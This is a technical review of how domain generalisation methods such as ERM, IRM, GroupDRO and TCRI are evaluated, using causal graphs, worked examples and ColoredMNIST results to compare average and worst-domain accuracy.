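| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| GroupDRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile risk, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
| Quantile risk, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile risk, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

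With α = 0.75, the mean loss was lower than ERM's, but the highest loss was slightly higher. GroupDRO, which optimises for the worst training camera, did worse than ERM on the worst test camera. However, the last column is based on a single camera per method, so small differences in it mean little.

Eastwood and colleagues conclude that domain generalisation had probably made progress that averages did not show. The camera results support this only weakly, because the new method also improved the mean. Their molecule dataset fits the claim better. ERM had the lowest mean loss (0.051, against 0.053 with α = 0.99), but its highest loss was 16.04, against 7.16 with α = 0.99. The 43,793 test domains averaged only 3.6 molecules each, so a few molecules may account for those maxima. They report only averages for PACS, VLCS and the other DomainBed photo collections, because they considered four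 or six domains too few to compare quantiles.

### Three causal graphs

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, offer a causal account of why a classifier would do badly in one domain. They assume that a hidden domain-general feature, $Z_{\text{dg}}$, and a hidden spurious feature, $Z_{\text{spu}}$, determine every image *X*. The domain can influence the spurious feature but has no direct effect on the label *Y*. They find that the possible causal structures reduce to three graphs, in which arrows point from cause to effect.

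| Graph | Arrows | Example | Is ERM enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | $Z_{\text{dg}} \to Y \to Z_{\text{spu}}$ | Vaccination rates affect the spread of a disease, which affects how much people cough | No |
| Anticausal | $Z_{\text{dg}} \leftarrow Y \to Z_{\text{spu}}$ | An illness causes some symptoms that are stable and others that vary with the season | No |
| Fully informative | $Y \leftarrow Z_{\text{dg}} \to Z_{\text{spu}}$ | Severity of illness affects both readmission to hospital and length of stay | Yes |

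In the third graph, length of stay correlates with readmission only because both depend on severity. Given severity, length of stay adds no information about readmission, so the best predictor on the pooled data can ignore it. This is an example of covariate shift, and Salaudeen and Koyejo call it easy. The proof, from *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), requires, among other things, that the domain-general features of a new domain fall within the range seen in training. It also concerns the ideal minimiser, whereas a network trained on limited data might still use length of stay if that were easier to detect than severity.

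The first two graphs are the hard cases because the spurious feature contains information about the label that the domain-general feature lacks, so a model that minimises average loss will use it. In a small simulation by Salaudeen and Koyejo, the label equals $Z_{\text{dg}}$ plus noise with standard deviation 0.25, and $Z_{\text{spu}}$ equals the label plus noise with standard deviation 0.1 in one training domain and 0.2 in the other. ERM gave the spurious feature a weight of 0.71 and the domain-general feature a weight of 0.29.

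The consequences follow from those weights. If the noise in the spurious feature has standard deviation σ, the mean squared error is

$$0.29^2\times 0.25^2+0.71^2\,\sigma^2 .$$

This gives errors of about 0.010 and 0.025 in the two training domains. A predictor that uses only $Z_{\text{dg}}$ has an error of 0.0625 in every domain, so ERM looks much better in training. In a new domain with σ = 1, ERM's error would be 0.51, about eight times that of the domain-general predictor.

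Salaudeen and Koyejo argue from this that researchers should look at the worst domain. They write that a model that relies on domain-general features should perform stably across domains, apart from differences in how difficult the domains are. The average can rise while worst-domain accuracy stays the same or falls, so a reader who sees only the average may wrongly conclude that generalisation has improved.

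Suppose shape gives the right label 75% of the time in each of four test domains, while colour gives it 90% of the time in three of them and 40% in the fourth. A classifier that uses only shape has an average and a minimum accuracy of 75%, while one that uses only colour has an average of 77.5% and a minimum of 40%. A method that switched from shape to colour would therefore move up a leaderboard that ranks by average accuracy.

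### What a low minimum can mean

A reader of a results table has to infer a model's features from its scores, which reverses the direction of the argument. A score in one domain may be low because the images there contain less information, as when a camera takes blurred pictures at night, rather than because of a spurious correlation. Salaudeen and Koyejo's phrase about difficulty covers this case, and their causal graph allows it because the distribution of the domain-general feature can differ between domains.

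Wrong labels have a similar effect. If a two-class classifier correctly classifies 95% of the images in every domain, but annotators mislabelled a random 20% of the images in one domain, its measured accuracy there would be 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%.

Accuracy in a domain also depends on its class frequencies. A classifier that recognises 95% of a common class and 60% of a rare one scores 91.5% in a domain where the common class is nine times as frequent, and 77.5% in one where the two are equally frequent. Reporting accuracy per class would show that the gap comes from the class frequencies, since the classifier's accuracy on each class is the same in both domains.

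In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) show that noise can distort training as well as evaluation. In their example, one domain always produces the value 0.1 and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as a single estimate of both domains' means, under squared-error loss.

| Estimate | Risk in domain 1 | Risk in domain 2 | Highest risk | Highest regret |
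|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-case objective selects 0.6, even though 0.3 is much better in the first domain and almost as good in the second. The risk in the second domain includes 0.25 of noise that no estimate can remove. Agarwal and Zhang therefore minimise the highest regret, where regret is the risk in a domain minus the lowest risk that any available predictor achieves there. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a related problem with GroupDRO. If one group has very noisy labels, the model either fits the noise or ends training with unequal losses.

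A benchmark also needs the comparison that regret makes with the lowest risk achievable on each domain. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) reports that its method finds this risk by running ERM on each domain separately. Researchers can similarly train a reference model on part of the test domain and test it on the rest. Zhang and colleagues did much the same for NICO++, though their model also saw the other domains. A domain is hard or badly labelled if both the reference model and the model under test score low on it, while a much higher score for the reference model shows that the model under test failed to transfer.

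The gap does not identify the cause of the failure, which could equally be an unfamiliar drawing style or a reversed correlation. The reference model can also rely on shortcuts. In the ColoredMNIST domain where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, a reference model trained there can learn the reversed rule and score 90%. A perfect shape-based classifier scores 75%, so it would appear to fall 15 points short.

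A better reference for that case is a model that has no access to the suspected feature. Eastwood and colleagues used one trained on grey digits, and it scored 72.1%. Researchers can rarely remove a feature this cleanly from photographs, but they can split the test images by whether the feature agrees with the label and compare accuracy on the two parts.

Regret should not replace the raw minimum either. Agarwal and Zhang give a second example in which one predictor has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 in two domains and another has risks of just over 0.5 and 0.4. A third predictor has no risk in the first domain, so regret there is measured against zero. Minimising the highest regret narrowly selects the first predictor, although its risk in the second domain is more than twice that of the second predictor. They consider the second predictor arguably the right choice.

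### What a high minimum can miss

Suppose that, in the invented digits example, colour gives the right label 92%, 90%, 88% and 85% of the time in the four test domains. The colour-only classifier then has a minimum of 85% and beats the shape-only classifier on both the average and the minimum. A high minimum rules out reliance on colour only if at least one test domain weakens or reverses the link between colour and label enough that a model relying on colour would score low there.

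Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, construct a case with binary variables in which ten causes and a random disturbance determine the label. Another variable reveals the disturbance almost perfectly in two source domains and not at all in the target domain. The table shows the error rates of three classifiers.

| What the classifier uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
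|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and the unstable variable | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A stable effect of the label | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The first classifier has the lowest worst-case error of the three over the two source domains, but it does worst in the target domain. The third classifier uses an effect of the label instead of its causes, and it performs almost as well in the target domain as in the sources. Performance in the target domain depends on whether the relation between feature and label is stable, not on which one causes the other.

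Jalaldoust and colleagues use causal assumptions to bound a classifier's error in a domain for which no data exist. The researcher supplies data from the source domains and a causal diagram that marks which mechanisms may differ in the target domain. The procedure then finds the classifier's highest error under any causal model that reproduces the source data and is consistent with the diagram. Jalaldoust and colleagues call the error partially transportable if the data and the diagram imply such an upper limit.

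For small discrete problems, the calculation replaces all unobserved influences with variables that select a response rule. If *X* and *Y* are binary and *X* affects *Y*, then *Y* can follow four rules: always 0, always 1, equal to *X*, or the opposite of *X*. The unknowns are the probabilities of these rules and of the two values of *X*. Mechanisms that the diagram marks as shared must have the same probabilities in the source and target domains, and an optimiser varies the other probabilities to maximise the error. For larger problems, neural networks represent the mechanisms.

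The result is a worst case over a stated set of domains, which the lowest of four benchmark scores cannot provide, but it is only as reliable as the diagram. A disease researcher may be able to say which mechanisms differ between hospitals, but it is harder to draw a convincing diagram of how paintings differ from cartoons.

### When ERM is optimal, and how many domains a method needs

In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) accept the emphasis on the worst case for safety-critical uses but find it too conservative elsewhere, because the next domain is not chosen to defeat a particular classifier. They add that many papers report a single unusually difficult split between training and test domains.

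They study a game over many rounds. In each round the learner chooses the parameters of a model and an opponent then chooses the next test domain, which must be a mixture of a fixed collection of domains. The learner sees that domain's loss and may update the model. After *T* rounds its regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\beta_t)-\min_{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\beta),$$

where $f_t(\beta_t)$ is the loss in round *t* and the second term is the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. For losses with a single, sufficiently curved minimum, an opponent can make any learner's regret grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of *T*. ERM on all the domains seen so far achieves that rate, so no other method can do better by more than a constant factor.

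Salaudeen and Koyejo cite this work as showing that ERM is optimal in both average and worst-case accuracy under weak conditions. The theorem is narrower. Its worst case is the worst sequence of domains, and it measures performance against a model with the lowest total loss, which is also the lowest average loss. In a single round, ERM can fail to minimise the highest domain loss even when the conditions hold. Suppose the losses in two domains are β² and 4(β − 1)². Minimising their average gives β = 0.8 and a highest loss of 0.64, whereas β = 2/3 gives a loss of about 0.44 in both domains.

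The mixture condition still helps interpret benchmarks. If the test domain is a mixture of the training domains, a classifier's accuracy there is a weighted average of its accuracies on new data from those domains, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. Test-domain accuracy clearly below the lowest validation accuracy among the training domains is therefore evidence that the condition fails. Salaudeen and Koyejo suspect that ERM does well on many benchmarks because the condition holds there, and they tested this by adding domains to ColoredMNIST.

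Rosenfeld and colleagues also let the opponent use mixtures with slightly negative weights, which extrapolate beyond the training domains. No learner can then guarantee that its average regret per round goes to zero. If the opponent must fix the whole sequence in advance, the lowest achievable regret grows as the square root of *T*. A version of ERM with added noise achieves this rate, but it is computationally intractable in general.

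A different explanation for ERM's strong record is that benchmarks have too few domains for any method to do well. Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (2024), give the learner unlimited data from each of *E* training domains. They prove that for some distribution over domains, the expected error still exceeds the best possible by at least

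$$c\,\min\left\{\frac{m-1}{Eh},\;\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right\},$$

where *m* is the number of distinct inputs, *h* measures how consistently the domains favour one label for an input, and *c* is a constant. When the domains are very inconsistent, the square root applies, and halving the excess error takes four times as many domains.

This is a bound on average error for the hardest distribution of domains in a class, so it does not give a minimum number of domains for PACS or any other real dataset. An algorithm may also use outside knowledge. A designer who knows that colour is irrelevant can remove it and needs no additional domains. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the theorem when they write that it predicts the failure of future algorithms on datasets such as ColoredMNIST. Their experiments do show that more domains help. On coloured digits with an uninformative colour in the test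 domain, ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with four training domains to 74.4% with 192, close to the limit of 75%.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask how many training domains a learner needs to achieve acceptable error in almost every domain, a goal closer to the worst-case objective. They assume that some classifier in the learner's class does acceptably in all domains. The number of domains needed rises with what they call the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of domains such that, for every way of splitting it in two, some classifier has low error on one part and high error on the other. Their upper and lower bounds on the number of domains needed match up to logarithmic factors. If all the domains are sufficiently similar, the dimension is 1.

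The method behind their upper bound minimises the highest error over the training domains, as GroupDRO does. That principle therefore has a guarantee when there are enough randomly drawn training domains. The two training domains of ColoredMNIST do not meet those conditions, since its designers chose them so that the third would reverse the correlation.

### The minimum as a statistic

The lowest of a few scores is a poor estimate of the lowest possible score, because the worst domains may be missing from the sample. If a classifier fails in a quarter of all domains, four random test domains will include none of the failures with probability 0.75⁴, or 32%. Bringing that probability below 5% takes 11 test domains, or 59 if the classifier fails in one domain out of twenty.

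Measurement error, by contrast, lowers the expected minimum. Suppose a method's true accuracy is 80 in each of four domains, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 1. The expected average is still 80, but the expected minimum is 79.0, because the lowest score is usually one with a negative error. The expected minimum falls to 78.7 with six domains and about 77.8 with 48, so minima from benchmarks with different numbers of domains are not directly comparable.

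The bias also varies between methods, because it grows with the noise in their scores. If the standard error were 3 instead of 1, the expected minimum over four domains would be 76.9, and the method would look less robust only because its scores were noisier. But if one domain is far below the others, the bias almost disappears, because that domain almost always comes last. The minimum then has that domain's standard error of 1, twice the standard error of the average.

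Repeated runs reduce the bias only if the researcher averages each domain's scores across runs before taking the minimum. Say the standard error of 1 comes from averaging three runs, each with a standard deviation of 1.73. The minimum of the averaged scores has an expected value of 79.0, as before. Taking the minimum within each run and then averaging gives 78.2. More runs bring the first figure closer to 80 but leave the second at 78.2, so papers that report worst-domain accuracy need to specify which method they used.

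The mean of the minima estimates the lowest score to expect from one round of training, while the minimum of the means estimates the method's accuracy on its hardest test domain. A researcher can avoid the downward bias in the second estimate by using half of the runs to identify the worst domain and the other half to measure accuracy there. More runs give no information about accuracy on domains that the benchmark leaves out.

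## Controlled experiments with coloured digits

In ColoredMNIST, the designers coloured handwritten digits and chose how well colour would predict the label in each domain. A reader can therefore calculate what a classifier would score in each domain if it relied on colour or ignored it, and compare the results with the scores of trained models. The same calculation is not possible for a collection of photographs, because nobody knows exactly how well the background or the drawing style predicts the label.

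### How the images get their labels and colours

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned MNIST, a standard collection of grey handwritten digits, into a task with two possible labels. They prepared each image in three steps.

1. Give the image a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with a probability of 25%. The result is the label that a classifier has to predict.
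3. Colour the digit green if the final label is 0 and red if it is 1, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the domain. This probability is 10%, 20% or 90%.

Salaudeen and Koyejo call the three domains +90%, +80% and −90%. In the −90% domain, colour indicates the wrong label for nine out of ten images.

The second step limits a classifier that uses only shape to 75% accuracy in every domain. Without this noise, shape alone would predict every label, and a model would gain little from using colour. Colour is assigned after the flips, based on the final label, so it contains information about which labels flipped that the digit's shape does not.

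The 70,000 images are all of MNIST. The original split has 30,000 training images in each of the +90% and +80% domains and 10,000 test images in the −90% domain, according to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020). Salaudeen and Koyejo give the total as 7,000, which is probably a mistake, since their experiments use a variant of the DomainBed code.

### Why ERM scores about 75, 75 and 10

Among images with the same label, colour and shape are independent. The best classifier for the pooled training data therefore adds up the evidence from the two. A feature that agrees with the label with probability *p* gets a weight equal to its log-odds,

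$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For shape, *p* is 0.75 and the weight is 1.10, whichever domain the researcher holds out. The weight of colour depends on the two domains left for training. If they are equally large, the calculation gives these predictions:

| Held-out domain | Colour agrees with label in training | Weight of colour | Weight of shape | Predicted accuracy | ERM's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
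| +90% | 45% | −0.20 | 1.10 | 75% | 71.8% |
| +80% | 50% | 0 | 1.10 | 75% | 72.8% |
| −90% | 85% | 1.73 | 1.10 | 10% | 10.0% |

When colour and shape point to different labels, the classifier follows the feature with the larger weight. In the first two rows, the training data include the −90% domain, which almost cancels the link between colour and label, so the classifier follows shape. In the last row, colour has the larger weight, so the classifier always follows colour and is wrong on 90% of the held-out images.

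The measured scores come from *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022). They fall two or three points short of 75 where shape decides, and match the prediction where colour does. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reach the same result for the −90% domain in a version of the task that replaces each image with two bits, one for shape and one for colour. They calculate that ERM's squared-error loss there is 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that always answers "undecided".

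ERM averages 51.5% accuracy over the three domains, about the same as a coin toss. A coin toss would be right half the time in every domain, but ERM is right more than 70% of the time in two domains and only 10% of the time in the third. This difference shows up in worst-domain accuracy, which is 10% for ERM and 50% for a coin toss, but not in the average.

A score of 10% in a task with two equally common labels is also easier to interpret than most low scores. Blurred images and randomly mislabelled ones pull accuracy towards 50%. A classifier falls far below 50% only if the correlation between the label and something it relies on has reversed. Inverting the answers of a classifier that scores 10% would give 90% accuracy.

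In the same preprint, ARM (adaptive risk minimisation), which Marvin Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, scored 81.9% on the +90% domain, 74.5% on +80% and 10.2% on −90%. Its average of 55.6% was the highest of the six existing methods and four points above ERM's, but its minimum was almost the same as ERM's. Salaudeen and Koyejo point out that most of the gain comes from the +90% domain.

That gain puts ARM above the 75% limit for a classifier that ignores colour, so ARM must be using colour there. Unlike the other methods, it adapts to a batch of unlabelled test images before classifying them. A batch shows whether red tends to go with high or low digits. ARM can learn to handle both cases when the training domains are +80% and −90%, but not when they are +90% and +80%, because it then never sees the link between colour and label reversed. Its higher average therefore probably reflects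 a real ability to adapt, but that ability fails exactly where ERM fails.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues created the dataset to test a training method of their own, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). They state its goal as a low error in the worst of all possible domains, so worst-domain accuracy is the natural measure of its success. IRM looks for a representation of the images, Φ, such that one and the same classifier on top of Φ is the best possible one in every training domain. Finding it exactly would mean solving one optimisation problem inside another. In practice they minimise

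$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the training domains, $R^e$ is the loss in domain *e*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Here Φ is the whole network, and *w* is a number that multiplies its output. The penalty measures the slope of the loss at *w* = 1. A slope other than zero means that the domain's loss would fall if the network became more confident, or less.

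The weights from the previous calculation show why this should work on ColoredMNIST. For a network that uses only colour, the correct weight is 2.20 in the +90% domain and 1.39 in the +80% domain. Any nonzero weight will make its predictions too cautious in one domain or too confident in the other, so the penalty will be above zero. For a network that uses only shape, the correct weight is 1.10 in both domains, so the penalty can fall to zero. The penalty is also zero for a network that outputs zero for every image, so only the first term of the sum discourages that solution.

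Arjovsky and colleagues trained on the +90% and +80% domains and tested on −90%. The table gives means over ten runs.

| Model | Accuracy in the training domains | Accuracy in the −90% domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The model trained on grey digits cannot use colour, so its accuracy shows how well a network of this kind can classify the digits without it. IRM came within about six points of that accuracy in the reversed domain. It needed only two training domains, although the proof that IRM works for linear models requires more domains as the number of input features grows.

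*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), a thesis that repeats the experiment, observes that the mix of digits and the frequency of each label are the same in all domains. This makes the experiment easier. It also suits conditional domain adaptation, a different family of methods that would fail if the mix of digits changed between domains. ColoredMNIST cannot show whether a method copes with such a change.

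Kamath and colleagues found a flaw in the practical version of IRM. They changed the two-bit task so that shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time and colour disagrees 20% or 25% of the time in training. When colour reverses, the squared-error loss is 0.18 for ideal IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the simplified form of IRM that the practical algorithm approximates. Adding training domains does not fix this. All three predictors choose the same labels and differ only in their confidence, so the flaw would not show up in either average or worst-domain accuracy.

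### How model selection undoes the training

In the 2022 preprint, IRM scored 10.0% on the −90% domain, no better than ERM and 57 points below its original result. IRM's hyperparameters were chosen by training-domain validation, which uses held-out images from the +90% and +80% domains. On those images, a network that follows colour is right 85% of the time, compared with at most 75% for one that follows shape. Choosing the model with the highest validation accuracy therefore discards the networks that ignore colour, even when training has produced some.

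Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, ran 12 algorithms and reported only the −90% domain for ColoredMNIST. With training-domain validation, all 12 scored between 9.7% and 10.5%. They then tried a rule that adds to the validation loss a measure of how much the network's features differ between domains, and excludes the 5% of models with the lowest validation loss. Nine of the 12 algorithms improved, but the best of them, VREx, which penalises differences in loss between training domains, reached only 15.6%.

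Oracle selection makes a larger difference. In the 2022 preprint, it raised accuracy on the −90% domain from 10.0% to 51.0% for IRM, 49.7% for VREx and 26.5% for ERM. Some of the training runs had evidently produced networks that relied less on colour. Low worst-domain accuracy on this benchmark can therefore result from the selection rule as much as from the algorithm.

### TCRI

Salaudeen and Koyejo's method, target-conditioned representation independence (TCRI), follows from the causal graphs in which the label causes a spurious feature. In ColoredMNIST, once the label is known, a digit's colour gives no further information about its shape. TCRI is designed to split the features a network extracts from an image into two sets that are likewise independent of each other given the label.

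During training, a shared classifier $\theta_c$ predicts the label from the first set of features, $\Phi_{\text{dg}}$, which should become the domain-general ones. Each training domain *e* also has its own classifier $\theta_e$, which uses both sets together. The second set, $\Phi_{\text{spu}}$, gives the network somewhere to put information that helps in one domain only. In the 2024 version, the method minimises the average over training domains of

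$$R^e(\theta_c\circ\Phi_{\text{dg}})+R^e\big(\theta_e\circ[\Phi_{\text{dg}},\Phi_{\text{spu}}]\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{HSIC}(\Phi_{\text{dg}},\Phi_{\text{spu}}\mid Y).$$

The last term is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a statistic that is close to zero when two sets of variables are independent. The method computes it separately for the images of each label, and β sets its weight. At test time, the method uses only the first set of features and the shared classifier.

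In Salaudeen and Koyejo's small simulation with two numerical features, ERM and IRM both gave the spurious feature a weight of 0.71, while TCRI gave it 0.06. On ColoredMNIST, TCRI reached an average accuracy of 59.6% and a worst-domain accuracy of 45.1%. ERM reached 51.6% and 10.0%, and no other method exceeded 52.0% on average or 10.2% in its worst domain. When Salaudeen and Koyejo removed the domain-specific classifiers, TCRI's average fell to 51.8% and its worst-domain accuracy to 27.7%.

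This comparison gave TCRI an advantage in model selection. Salaudeen and Koyejo chose its hyperparameters by how independent the two sets of features were on held-back training images, and chose those of the other methods by validation accuracy, which favours colour. With oracle selection for everyone, TCRI averaged 70.0% according to the text (70.4% in the tables), with a minimum of 65.7%. IRM then had 68.9% and 62.0%. TCRI's lead over IRM in the worst domain shrank from 35 points to fewer than four, with an uncertainty of almost five points on IRM's figure. (The same table gives ERM a minimum of 38.4%, but an identical figure with an identical error appears for ERM on another dataset, so it may be a copying error.)

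A further test checked whether the two sets of features had separated. With the +90% domain held out, the classifier trained for the +80% domain scored 79.9% on new images from that domain, and the one trained for −90% scored 20.1% on the same images. A classifier that used only colour would score 80% and 20%. The shared classifier scored between 68.5% and 69.0% in all three domains, as expected if it ignored colour.

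The result is less clear-cut when the −90% domain is held out, which is the case that matters. The shared classifier then scored 65.6% on +90%, 63.4% on +80% and 44.1% on −90%. A classifier that ignored colour would have scored about the same on all three, so the shared classifier still relied partly on colour.

One possible reason is that independence is symmetric. A network that put colour in the first set of features and shape in the second would satisfy the condition equally well. With the −90% domain held out, it would also have a lower training loss, because colour is the better predictor in both training domains. The 2022 version of TCRI included IRM's penalty, which penalises reliance on colour, but the 2024 objective omits it. Results on the −90% domain also varied widely, with a mean of 45.9% and an error of 6.9 points.

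### A classifier that learns nothing has a minimum of 50

A program that gives every image the same label scores about 50% in every domain of ColoredMNIST. Its worst-domain accuracy is therefore higher than ERM's 10.0% and the 45.1% that TCRI reached in 2024. A leaderboard that ranked methods only by worst-domain accuracy would put this program first.

The objection also applies to real results. The 2022 preprint tested two versions of TCRI, one that uses the independence statistic and one that penalises covariance instead.

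| Classifier | +90% | +80% | −90% | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label for every image | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Perfect reading of shape | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| ERM (2022) | 71.8 | 72.8 | 10.0 | 51.5 | 10.0 |
| ARM (2022) | 81.9 | 74.5 | 10.2 | 55.6 | 10.2 |
| TCRI with covariance (2022) | 54.7 | 56.4 | 50.6 | 53.9 | 50.6 |
| TCRI with HSIC (2022) | 54.7 | 60.1 | 53.0 | 55.9 | 53.0 |
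| TCRI with HSIC (2024) | 67.2 | 65.6 | 45.9 | 59.6 | 45.1 |

ARM and the 2022 version of TCRI with HSIC have nearly the same average, but their minima differ by 43 points. The minimum correctly shows that TCRI did not follow colour into the reversed domain. TCRI had also learned rather little about shape, which the minimum does not show. Its best score was 60.1%, well below ERM's in the same domain. The covariance version did only slightly better than guessing.

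Salaudeen and Koyejo take the small variation in accuracy between domains as evidence that TCRI uses information that holds in all of them, but the accuracy of guessing varies even less. Their selection rule may also have contributed to the low scores, because a feature that is the same for every image is independent of everything and would pass the rule's independence test perfectly. With oracle selection, the HSIC version scored 68.2%, 67.7% and 56.4%, so training had produced better models than those the rule selected.

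Readers can judge a minimum on this dataset only with two other numbers beside it, the 50% that guessing achieves and the 75% that a perfect reader of shape achieves. One can also put a score *a* on a scale between them,

$$\frac{a-50}{75-50}.$$

On this scale, the worst-domain score is −1.6 for ERM. For the 2024 version of TCRI it is −0.2, or 0.63 with oracle selection. A negative value means that the model does worse than guessing in at least one domain. A value just above zero may mean only that the model has learned very little, which a high average would rule out.

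For photographs, the lower limit is easy to find because it is the accuracy of always choosing the most common class. The upper limit is harder to find, but it is known for the coloured digits because Arjovsky and colleagues chose the amount of label noise.

### Adding a fourth domain

In the 2022 preprint, Salaudeen and Koyejo added a fourth domain to ColoredMNIST to test whether ERM does well when the test domain is close to a mixture of the training domains. Colour agreed with the label in the new domain 70% of the time in one experiment (+70%) and 20% of the time in the other (−80%). They held out each domain in turn and used oracle selection for all methods. The averages and minima below are calculated from their per-domain figures.

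| Added domain | Method | +90% | +80% | Added | −90% | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +70% | ERM | 72.8 | 74.7 | 73.3 | 16.3 | 59.3 | 16.3 |
| +70% | GroupDRO | 71.0 | 72.2 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 62.6 | 36.4 |
| +70% | IRM | 49.0 | 54.2 | 50.3 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| −80% | ERM | 58.4 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 52.6 | 60.6 | 52.6 |
| −80% | GroupDRO | 69.7 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 69.7 |
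| −80% | IRM | 56.7 | 56.6 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 51.6 |

ERM's average accuracy is almost the same in the two experiments, but its worst-domain accuracy is 36 points higher in the second. With +70% added, all the training domains for the −90% test link colour to the label in the same direction. Colour then agrees with the label in 80% of the training images, and its weight (1.39) is still higher than that of shape (1.10). With −80% added, colour agrees with the label in only 63% of the training images, and its weight is 0.55.

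IRM's results again show why a chance level is needed. With +70% added, IRM has the highest minimum of the three methods, but its average is 49.3%, no better than guessing. An overly strong penalty would have this effect, since a network can avoid the penalty by always outputting zero.

Salaudeen and Koyejo expected ERM to learn domain-general features in the second experiment, but the results only partly support this. By the calculation above, the best classifier for the pooled data would classify by shape and score 75% in every domain. ERM scored between 52.6% and 67.0%. GroupDRO came much closer to 75%, perhaps because a network that classifies by colour is wrong on 80% of the images in the −80% training domain, and GroupDRO is designed to reduce the highest training error. The −90% domain is also not strictly a mixture of the others, because no mixture of them can have a reversed link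 stronger than −80%.

In both experiments, the training domains are +90%, +80% and −90% when the added domain is held out. ERM scored 73.3% when the test domain was +70% and 64.2% when it was −80%. ERM seems to have kept some of its reliance on colour, even with a reversed domain in its training data. Oracle selection could choose different models for the two tests, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

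Salaudeen and Koyejo admit that in practice it is hard to tell which of these two situations a benchmark resembles. The main sign they offer is that ERM and the other methods perform alike when ERM is adequate. Their own results on the standard three domains weaken that sign, because with training-domain validation, ERM, IRM, VREx and GroupDRO all averaged between 51.5% and 51.8% even though all failed completely on the reversed domain.

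### When a method can learn to ignore a spurious feature

The fourth domain helped most when it differed from the others. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, give a mathematical account of this. They assume a linear model with normally distributed variables, in which *k* of *d* dimensions contain the stable information and the rest are spurious. They write γ for the largest typical difference between domains in how a spurious feature behaves. If the domains differ in how strongly the label affects each spurious feature, and these differences cover all the spurious directions, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional to

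$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of domains. Halving the difference between the domains quadruples the data needed, whereas halving the number of domains only doubles it. If the spurious features behave identically in all training domains, no amount of data is enough. A few very different domains can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

Their other main result concerns computing time. They construct cases in which the training data contain enough information to find the stable feature, because a program that tries every possibility would find it from a moderate number of examples. Any fast algorithm that did the same, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, would also solve the problem of finding a hidden sparse pattern, which they assume to be hard. Two training domains are enough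 for the construction. The assumption resembles widely used ones but does not follow from them, and the cases are worst cases built for the proof. The result shows that a method could fail even when the domains are informative, but not that this happens on any benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues count ColoredMNIST among the easier cases, because simple correlations reveal the spurious feature. If labels, colours and digit groups are each coded as −1 and +1, the correlation between colour and label is 0.8 in the +90% domain and 0.6 in the +80% domain, while the correlation between shape and label is 0.5 in both. A program that received colour and shape as separate inputs could keep the one whose correlation doesn't change. This is harder for a neural network because it receives pixels instead.

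They also trained networks on a version of ColoredMNIST. With 500 training images, a model given only grey digits correctly classified 82.0% of images from a new domain, compared with 72.0% for IRM and 69.0% for ERM. With 2,000 images, the scores were 93.0%, 91.0% and 90.0%. All three exceed the 75% limit that 25% label noise sets on the standard dataset, so this version must be different, and the figures are not comparable with those of Arjovsky and colleagues or Salaudeen and Koyejo.

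In that version, differences between training domains affected worst-group accuracy more than overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues varied how much the probability of a swapped colour differed between training domains. When the difference rose from 0 to 0.8, ERM's overall accuracy rose from 82% to 92% and its worst-group accuracy from 54% to 76%. IRM's overall accuracy rose from 84% to 95% and its worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84%. IRM's worst-group accuracy was already seven points higher than ERM's when the training domains were identical. Its penalty had no differences between domains to act on there, so part of its advantage must have another source, such as a general restraint on the network's confidence.

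Zhou and colleagues expect the photographs in DomainBed to be harder than coloured digits. The spurious features in the photographs are subtler and involve many dimensions at once, so comparing a few correlations between domains is less likely to expose them.

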